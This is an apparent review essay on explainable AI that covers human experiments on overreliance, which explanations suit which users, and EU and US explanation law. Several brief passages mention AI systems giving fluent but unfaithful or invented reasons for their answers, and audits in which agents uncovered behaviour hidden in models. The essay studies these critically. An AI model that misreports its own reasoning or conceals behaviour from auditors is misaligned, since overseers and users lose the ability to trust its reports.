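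It is hard to find experiments in which people use probes, sparse autoencoder features or attribution graphs to predict what a model will do. Lincroft and colleagues' study of their patching tool left it unclear whether non-experts understood the model better afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles and similar tools with AI agents, which gained nothing from them, but people might do better or worse. Hong and Roth's AI judge matched their volunteers poorly, which is a reason not to assume that AI can stand in for people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues similarly recommend using their simulated reasoners to develop hypotheses, not to replace studies with people.

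Researchers could run the missing experiments with existing methods. They might show one group the attribution graph for the question about Dallas and another group only the question and answer, then ask both to predict the model's answers to new questions. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the model would have to get some of the new questions wrong. Otherwise, anyone who knows the state capitals could predict its answers well without the graph.

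## Do explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

Even if an explanation doesn't help people predict a model, it might help them catch its mistakes. To test this, researchers show people a model's output, let them accept or reject it, and compare their decisions with the correct answers. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance.

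Total accuracy can hide changes in both. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the bank model's decisions, 80 of which are right, and then 100 similar ones with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 68 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Officer's total correct | 68 + 10 = 78 | 73 + 6 = 79 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the model 87 times instead of 78. Total accuracy barely changes, but the officer catches 6 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10. With or without explanations, the officer does worse than the model alone, which gets 80 right.

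The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right only half the time, and the officer accepted the same shares of right and wrong decisions as before, explanations would lower the officer's accuracy from about 68% to 61%. Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about accuracy even if explanations change people's behaviour in the same way in both.

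### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the models were much better than people at the task. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews in which people alone got 51% right, the model alone 87%, and people with the model 75%. When the model is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

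Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. In one type of task, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. In the other, they answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also got an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, and for the law school questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

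On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and 89% with the model's answer and confidence, which was also more than the model got on its own. With LIME highlights added, they got 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the loan example.

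The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. This made people agree less with its uncertain answers, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, probably because they still had to work out which of those answers were wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, with highlights raising accuracy by 5 points on the cases the model got wrong. Most of these were reviews that people usually judged correctly on their own, and participants learned the right answer after each review. The researchers suggest that people saw the model make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

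Reviews that combine many experiments haven't found a benefit from explanations either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes a smaller meta-analysis that compared AI help with and without explanations. It included only the nine studies that qualified and found no significant effect on classification performance.

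Explanations may help in some settings and harm in others, which these averages would hide. Results in the larger analysis varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of chatbots.

Whether people were better at the task than the AI mattered much more. When they were, the two together usually did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who know a subject well are better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

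### Making mistakes cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that these disappointing results arise because overreliance is a choice about effort. A person can accept the model's answer without thinking, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, reading and judging the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

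They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI suggested. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so people could follow the path and look for a crossing instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, the path made no difference to overreliance when the mazes were small (10 by 10 squares) and people could easily solve them themselves. When the mazes were large (50 by 50), the path clearly reduced overreliance. The researchers had also expected a reduction for medium-sized mazes, but that result was inconclusive.

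Next, they replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong answers, and the directions were no better than having no explanation. When the researchers instead coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, people accepted no wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also relied on wrong answers less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

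Mazes are close to a best case for explanations. The path contains everything needed to check the answer, and everybody knows you can't walk through walls. It wouldn't matter if a separate program had drawn the path, because people are checking whether the exit is right, not how the AI found it. Few real explanations let people check the answer this way. If the bank's model refuses an applicant because "the form gives no income for last year", the loan officer can look at the form. If the explanation is that existing debt took 2 points off the score, the officer still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people can't necessarily tell from methods such as SHAP whether an output is correct.

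### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong evidence

Heatmaps raise this problem in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

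For three of the cases, the clinicians saw the output of an ordinary model, and for three others, the output of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

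| | Output only | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have helped slightly when the models were biased, but the difference wasn't significant. The data are consistent with anything from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, and even a 7-point gain wouldn't have made up for the harm from the biased models.

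When a model was reacting to age, the heatmaps did highlight signs of it, such as low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. But a clinician had to understand what the highlighting meant, realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and then diagnose the patient without the model's help. The heatmap did not help with that last step, which is the hardest. A faithful explanation can therefore reveal that a model used bad evidence without stopping people from following the model's output.

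Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's output. Adding a gradient heatmap brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain wasn't significant.

Pafla and colleagues tested whether people's highlighting works better than a machine's. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and to explain their answers by highlighting the passage or in writing. They then showed 136 other people a passage, a question, an answer and usually an explanation, and asked whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, one answer gave Genghis Khan's posthumous title as "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but according to the passage it was Khagan.

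People found human highlighting much more helpful than heatmaps from integrated gradients. But those who saw the heatmaps judged 81% of answers correctly (97 of 120), compared with 72% (92 of 128) for those who saw human highlighting and 79% (95 of 120) for those who saw no explanation. These differences weren't significant, though with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers speculate that people checked the answers more carefully because the heatmaps seemed less helpful, and people did take longer when they saw heatmaps.

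Across all groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, even though they could have checked every answer against the passage on the screen. People who trusted the AI more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38). The study's design partly explains this, since anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models explain most of their answers, usually without being asked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that models present made-up content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so people may mistake polished writing for reliable information.

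In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included supporting details as a justification, and whether it included links to sources.

Justifications made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its justification contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 justifications for wrong answers did, so this result is less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that explaining why a model is unsure, instead of why its answer is right, could draw attention to such contradictions.

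In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people can't check an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had got half of them wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judgements correct |
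|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. One-sided reasons fit that conclusion better, though they raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. Reasons for and against look best, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each of these percentages comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

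A confusing chain of thought may have worked as a warning. When people found the chain of thought unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful. Of the explanations, people most often found the one-sided reasons helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time, compared with 57% for chains of thought), even though a different model had written those reasons after the AI had answered.

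### How well does the verification account fit?

Much of this evidence fits the idea that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. A path through a maze and a link to a source both let people check an answer, and both reduced overreliance. Most heatmaps and one-sided arguments don't let people check the answer. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that feature scores may indicate what is relevant but typically don't let people verify a recommendation. The idea also agrees with the proof by Chen and colleagues that an explanation can't reveal a model's errors to someone who knows nothing about the task, since even checking a path through a maze requires knowing what a wall is.

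Some results don't fit this account as well. People who noticed that Theta had contradicted itself had found a reason to doubt the answer without verifying anything. If reasons for and against do help people who can't solve the problem, they probably work in a similar way. These cases would fit a broader account, in which an explanation helps when it makes a mistake visible to the reader. But Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps made a mistake visible to anyone who could interpret them, and clinicians still followed the biased models.

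The account is also too easy to apply after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the law school arguments were too hard to follow. That may be right, but one could say something similar about almost any experiment where explanations didn't help. The maze studies are more convincing because the researchers decided in advance which mazes and explanations would make checking easier, but the prediction for medium-sized mazes wasn't confirmed.

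Even when an answer is easy to check, people may not check it. In one version of Pafla and colleagues' experiment, the software highlighted the AI's answer in the passage, so people knew where to look. They judged 86 of 120 answers correctly, no better than the 95 of 120 for people who got no highlighting. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people often judge an explanation by whether it matches what they expected to see. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this: people agreed with a model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. A loan officer who expects debt to be the problem may accept a refusal attributed to debt without looking at the file.

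Software can push people to think, for example by making them wait for an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct outputs. Participants did best with the versions of the software they liked and trusted least.

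## Which explanations suit which users?

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same kind of task and averaged the results. But an engineer repairing the bank's model wants to know different things than a rejected applicant does, and can do much more with the answer. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by their goal and by what they know. Developers typically know a lot about models but little about lending or medicine, which loan officers and doctors know much better than they know models. Auditors know something of both, and borrowers and patients know little of either.

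Dhar and colleagues then assign circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders to developers, feature attribution to developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations to auditors, professionals and the people affected by a decision. These pairings are sensible, but they rest on argument rather than experiments. They also leave out everyday chatbot users, who both request an output and act on it, usually with no duty to check it.

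### Who needs the true reason?

Sheh and Monteath think the source of an explanation matters more for some purposes than for others. Investigators of a self-driving car accident need introspective information, as do officials checking whether a system obeys the law. An explanation fitted to the car's behaviour afterwards might match everything the car did that day and still lead engineers to the wrong fault. The explanation doesn't have to be easy to read, because investigators have good reason to put in the effort.

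Someone who asks a service robot why it took a strange route has less at stake. The answer only has to match the person's expectations to the robot's behaviour, so Sheh and Monteath don't think it needs to come from introspection. They even suggest that an explanation the person will understand and accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour wherever people are likely to see it.

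But lay users are also the least able to notice when an explanation is false. Sheh and Monteath write that an end-user may find it impossible to tell an introspective explanation from one made up afterwards. The robot's owner has only the explanation to go on, whereas an engineer who doubts it can inspect the model or run another test.

There is some evidence that false explanations do the most harm to people who know least. Baer and colleagues summarise an experiment from *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) in which people identified birds with an AI's help, and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong or didn't fit the picture. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people sorted buildings by architectural style with the help of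 written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people do worse with the AI. They also did worse on their own afterwards, presumably because they had learned something false about architecture.

So Sheh and Monteath's exemption seems safe only where a wrong expectation does little harm and people soon discover it. Being an "everyday" user doesn't guarantee that. The bank's letter about high debt met their condition until the second refusal. How faithful an explanation has to be depends more on what the person will do because of it than on how much they know about AI.

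### Developers and researchers

Developers want to know what makes a model fail and what they should change. They have the weights, the training data and the necessary skill, so they can use almost every method. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to find out how their models worked, and some described explanations as a debugging tool.

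Explanation tools don't necessarily work well. Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often give conflicting explanations, and that people rarely have a good way to choose between them.

An unfaithful explanation can lead a developer to spend weeks on the wrong bug. But developers can tolerate more errors than other users, because they can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Anthropic's researchers did this when a natural language autoencoder led them to suspect that Claude's training data contained untranslated answers. Individual successes like this don't show whether developers generally fix more bugs with a tool than without it.

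People disagree about whether research on explanations already serves this group too well. Martens and colleagues repeat a well-known complaint that AI researchers build explanations that interest AI researchers. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes a position paper by Biecek and Samek that divides the field into a "red" half, for exploring and debugging models, and a "blue" half, for trust, ethics and law. Biecek and Samek consider the red half relatively untapped. Both complaints could be right, because a method can be interesting enough to publish and still be of little use to an engineer with a broken model.

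### Auditors and regulators

An auditor checks whether a model breaks a rule or could do harm, usually across thousands of decisions. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems, divides this group into safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*). A certifier needs to know how the developers checked the system, while an investigator needs to know what happened in one accident.

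Winikoff and colleagues prefer explanations that come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did and which factors it considered, like an aircraft's flight recorder. MYCIN kept such a record. The bank could keep one for a neural network too, but a log of activations would be no easier to read than the network itself. If the explanation comes from a separate stand-in model, they want somebody to check it against the real system by varying the supposed reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. An auditor can use the same test to discover the role of an applicant's postcode.

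Auditors need faithful explanations more than most users do, partly because the company they are auditing may not want them to find problems. A lender, for example, can choose a counterfactual that hides the role of gender. Martens and colleagues point out that an explanation simple enough for a customer may also leave out what a regulator needs. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues also consider verifiability essential for compliance checks, meaning that somebody can use the explanation to compare the model's behaviour with established expert knowledge.

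The most relevant tests are those of introspection adapters and natural language autoencoders, which helped AI agents uncover behaviour that researchers had hidden in models. A human auditor has less patience for reading thousands of answers but may be better at noticing an odd one, so the results could be better or worse with human auditors. Auditors also often lack access to the weights, which limits them to methods that work from inputs and outputs.

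### Professionals who decide with a model's help

Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for doctors and loan officers, who have to decide whether to follow the model in a particular case. Krutský and colleagues don't name a method, but they want the explanation to be verifiable and to stay the same when the input changes slightly, because expert judgements usually do.

The explanations that professionals are most likely to get have done poorly in tests. In the experiment with 457 clinicians, heatmaps didn't significantly protect them from biased models, even though the heatmaps pointed to the wrong evidence. An explanation that a loan officer can check directly, such as a missing income figure, ought to work better, even if the model didn't rely on it. But only a faithful explanation will help the officer decide whether to trust the model with the next hundred applications.

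Habiba and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which doctors, other healthcare workers and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a conversation. They wanted to treat the model as a colleague who can account for a decision. Chatbots now make such conversations easy, but a fluent reply may have no connection to the original decision. People also don't necessarily make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Pafla and colleagues' participants found highlighting by humans more helpful than heatmaps but did no better with it.

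Experts may need less detail than one would expect. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, reviews psychological research on how people understand numbers and texts. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means for the person's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. People store both the detail and the gist, and experts rely on the gist more than novices do.

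His example is a choice between programs that detect malicious accounts. One has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flags is malicious. A novice picks it, but an expert distrusts the perfect score because a program can get one by flagging only a handful of obvious cases. The expert uses no more numbers than the novice but knows what this one is likely to mean.

People may also be experts in only part of what their job title covers. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reviews research in which experts handled familiar material faster and more accurately than novices but lost this advantage on unfamiliar material. It adds that some explanations may only slow experts down when they know the material. A loan officer with twenty years of mortgage experience might find an explanation of a mortgage decision tedious but need a detailed explanation of a farm loan decision.

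Tailoring explanations to expert taste can also hide what a model relies on. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app compared several types of explanation. They tended to prefer one that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their photograph, but they found some of the boxes uninteresting. "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet," one said. Participants suggested having experts select the parts so that explanations show what birdwatchers would look at. This would make the explanations more plausible, but if the classifier does rely on the feet, the selection would hide that from birdwatchers, who ought to know it.

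### People affected by a decision

When a bank refuses someone credit, they may want to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what to do next. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", two questions that are easy to confuse. An explanation of the model answers only the first. If the model uses postcodes because they happen to predict repayment, the applicant's postcode is a true reason for the refusal but does not measure their ability to repay.

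Martens and colleagues, Dhar and colleagues, and Krutský and colleagues all favour counterfactuals for this group, or at least explanations people can act on. In one of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses an applicant who would have been approved if they had earned $200 more. The bank sends a SHAP list of the 100 most important features, but the applicant would almost certainly rather be told about the $200.

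Yet even a short explanation may not satisfy the people who most want one. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared counterfactuals with factual explanations, which give the reasons for the actual output, in a text classification experiment. Factual explanations suited people who had expected the output, but neither kind seemed appropriate for people who were surprised by it. Refused applicants who ask for an explanation have often expected approval, so neither kind may suit them.

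Applicants badly need faithful explanations because they can't inspect the model, see only their own case, and may spend months acting on what the bank tells them. There is little evidence that explanations help them. The closest experiments, on changing a wine's classification and guessing a model's house prices, offered little support, and neither involved people whose own loan or job was at stake.

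### What the law lets them demand

American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The rule, which Broniatowski quotes, also requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the explanation must be faithful to the model. The bank's letter about high debt would break the rule even if it convinced the applicant, because the model relied on the postcode.

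In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data.

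The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

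The other law is the AI Act. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike the GDPR rule, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, education and law enforcement. Critical infrastructure is also high-risk but is exempt from Article 86.

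An applicant would demand the explanation from the bank, even if another company built the model. It is less clear what the bank would have to do. According to Krutský and colleagues, legal scholars dispute whether the Act requires technical explanation methods. The bank might be able to comply by stating that a model scored the application, that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and that missed payments were decisive. Checking whether missed payments were decisive would require examining the model.

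It is also unclear when people can start using this right. The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the general date didn't move, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the draft of the amendment, in which the delay applied to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay may not cover it.

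On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. A bank could still argue that the rules defining high-risk systems are in Chapter III, so Article 86 has nothing to refer to until December 2027. Applicants may also not know that such a system is being used on them. The duty to tell them has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling rests on data protection law, so the AI Act's timetable doesn't affect it.

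### Everyday chatbot users

Chatbot users mostly want to know whether an answer is right and whether they can rely on it. To help them judge this, an explanation can be about the subject and needn't describe the model, as in Sarkar's example of a spreadsheet formula.

In the experiments, explanations that help people check the answer, such as links to sources, worked better than written justifications. Reasons for and against an answer look promising for people who can't check it, but the experiment that tested them was too small to be conclusive.

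Sometimes users do ask about the model itself. For example, someone who has mentioned a political opinion may wonder whether the chatbot agreed only to please them. Faithfulness then matters a great deal, and an ordinary chatbot's self-report can't be relied on to be faithful.

Chatbots would score well on some measures of transparency even if their explanations were unreliable. On IEEE P7001's 0-to-5 scale for end users, a system reaches level 3 if it can answer "why?" questions about specific cases and level 4 if it can answer "what if?" questions. Any modern chatbot will answer both fluently and at length. This is why Winikoff and colleagues' own scoresheet also covers how reliable the explanations are and what anyone has done to ensure this. In their view, a system that invents its reasons can be worse than one that gives none.

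### One person, several groups

Designers can't reliably choose an explanation based on the user's job. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and nearly all of them had worked in more than one role. A developer might also train users, and a user might write some code. People in different roles often wanted the same things explained, in the same way.

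Several also said they didn't need to know how the system works, which surprised the researchers. People more often asked for information about the data, such as what the developers had trained the system on and whether it resembled the data in use now, or for more examples of how the system responds to different inputs. Sheh and Monteath had complained that researchers neglect explanations of how training shaped a model, and these interviews suggest that users want them. People also wanted to try the system themselves, especially on unusual cases, and to talk to the engineers. One person had learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from any official explanation.

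Some users needed an explanation mainly to pass it on to someone else. One interviewee described giving a commander an answer while admitting to not knowing how the system had produced it. The practitioners in Habiba and colleagues' study also named communication with non-technical people as a recurring problem. Similarly, when an applicant asks why the bank refused a loan, the loan officer needs to understand the explanation and be able to repeat it in plain words.

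All 18 interviewees had postgraduate degrees and none was simply a member of the public, so the interviews provide little evidence about borrowers or chatbot users. The interviewees also described what they wanted, which may differ from what would help them.

People with the same job differ too. According to Broniatowski's review, people who are good with numbers get more from percentages and are less easily misled by them. Some people enjoy mental effort and compare details, while others go with their first impression. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of how understandable a system is could apply to everyone. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) also cites earlier research which found that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them. However, most of Broniatowski's evidence comes from outside AI and is far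 from enough to justify a separate explanation for each personality.

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. According to a summary by Hecate He (2021), both groups also liked humanlike explanations but disagreed about what made them humanlike. Both found uses for the explanations that the designers hadn't intended. The bird app's users reacted to numbers in a similar way. Some found them overwhelming, but people liked seeing a final score because they took it as a sign of the AI's confidence. A developer who adds a number to make an explanation more precise may make it more persuasive instead.

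### One set of scores for three readers

Software can rewrite the same evidence for different people. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for predictions of diabetes and stroke. The system starts with a fixed record of one case, containing the prediction and the SHAP score of each feature. One language model plans a text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, and a second writes it. A third compares the text with the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

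This check can catch serious errors. One draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons the model had predicted a stroke, although both had counted against that prediction. The reviewing model flagged the error for correction.

The final texts for patients still lost a good deal of the SHAP evidence. Musicco and colleagues had another language model read each version and measured how much of that evidence it could recover, on a scale from 0 (nothing matches the record) to 1 (everything does).

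| What the text preserves | Clinician | Data scientist | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's measurements | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.000 |
| Whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| The order of importance | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.789 |

The designers left out the measurements on purpose, and most patients probably won't miss them. They also chose to reorder the features for the patient version, moving those that people can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places and the others down by 0.31.

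Suppose age contributed most to a prediction of diabetes and body mass index came second. If the text lists body mass index first, the patient may believe that weight was the main reason. The system's rules forbid lifestyle advice, and this order comes close to giving it. It would be safer to keep the true order and mark separately which features the patient can change. A SHAP score also doesn't show what would happen if the patient lost weight, so the model's prediction might not change in the way the text implies.

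The loss of direction is harder to defend, because a patient can't understand a prediction without knowing which facts counted for it and which against. Simple writing doesn't seem to require this loss. Two language models, each given a single instruction to write for patients, produced texts that scored 0.99 on direction. AI judges still ranked the new system's patient texts higher, but they were judging how well the texts suited the audience, which is apparently a poor guide to how much of the evidence they keep.

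Musicco and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate the texts, five for each audience. Clinicians gave theirs 4.7 out of 5 for understanding, and the "patients", lay people who were not necessarily ill, gave theirs 4.2. Patients were much less sure that the text increased their trust in the system (3.0, against 4.1 for clinicians). With so few people, these ratings are only preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether readers could predict the model's output or notice its mistakes. The models were right only 68% of the time on diabetes and 77% on stroke, so patients had some reason for caution.

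Bello and colleagues likewise propose using language models to put explanations into plain words for the public, but they illustrate the idea with examples and don't test it on readers.

### Proposed and tested matches

The table separates the matches that researchers have proposed, or that follow from their arguments, from the studies that come closest to testing them. Several of those studies used other people or AI agents in place of the intended users.

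| Group and question | Proposed match | Need for faithfulness | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers and researchers:** What makes the model fail, and what should we change? | Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing | High, but they can test a doubtful explanation | Single successes, such as the untranslated training answers found with a natural language autoencoder |
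| **Auditors and regulators:** Does the model break a rule or hide something? | Logs, probes, feature attribution, counterfactuals | Very high, since the audited company may gain from a misleading account | AI agents uncovered more hidden behaviour with introspection adapters than with other tools |
| **Professionals:** Should I follow this output? | Counterfactuals, evidence they can check, conversation | High for judging the model, lower for checking a single answer | Heatmaps didn't significantly protect clinicians from biased models |
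| **People affected by a decision:** Why me, was it fair, and what can I change? | Counterfactuals | Very high, since they act on the explanation and can't check it | People shown counterfactuals for house prices didn't predict the model significantly better |
| **Chatbot users:** Is this answer right? | Links to sources, reasons for and against | Low for explaining the subject, high for explaining the model | Links reduced reliance on wrong answers; GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised confidence far more than accuracy |
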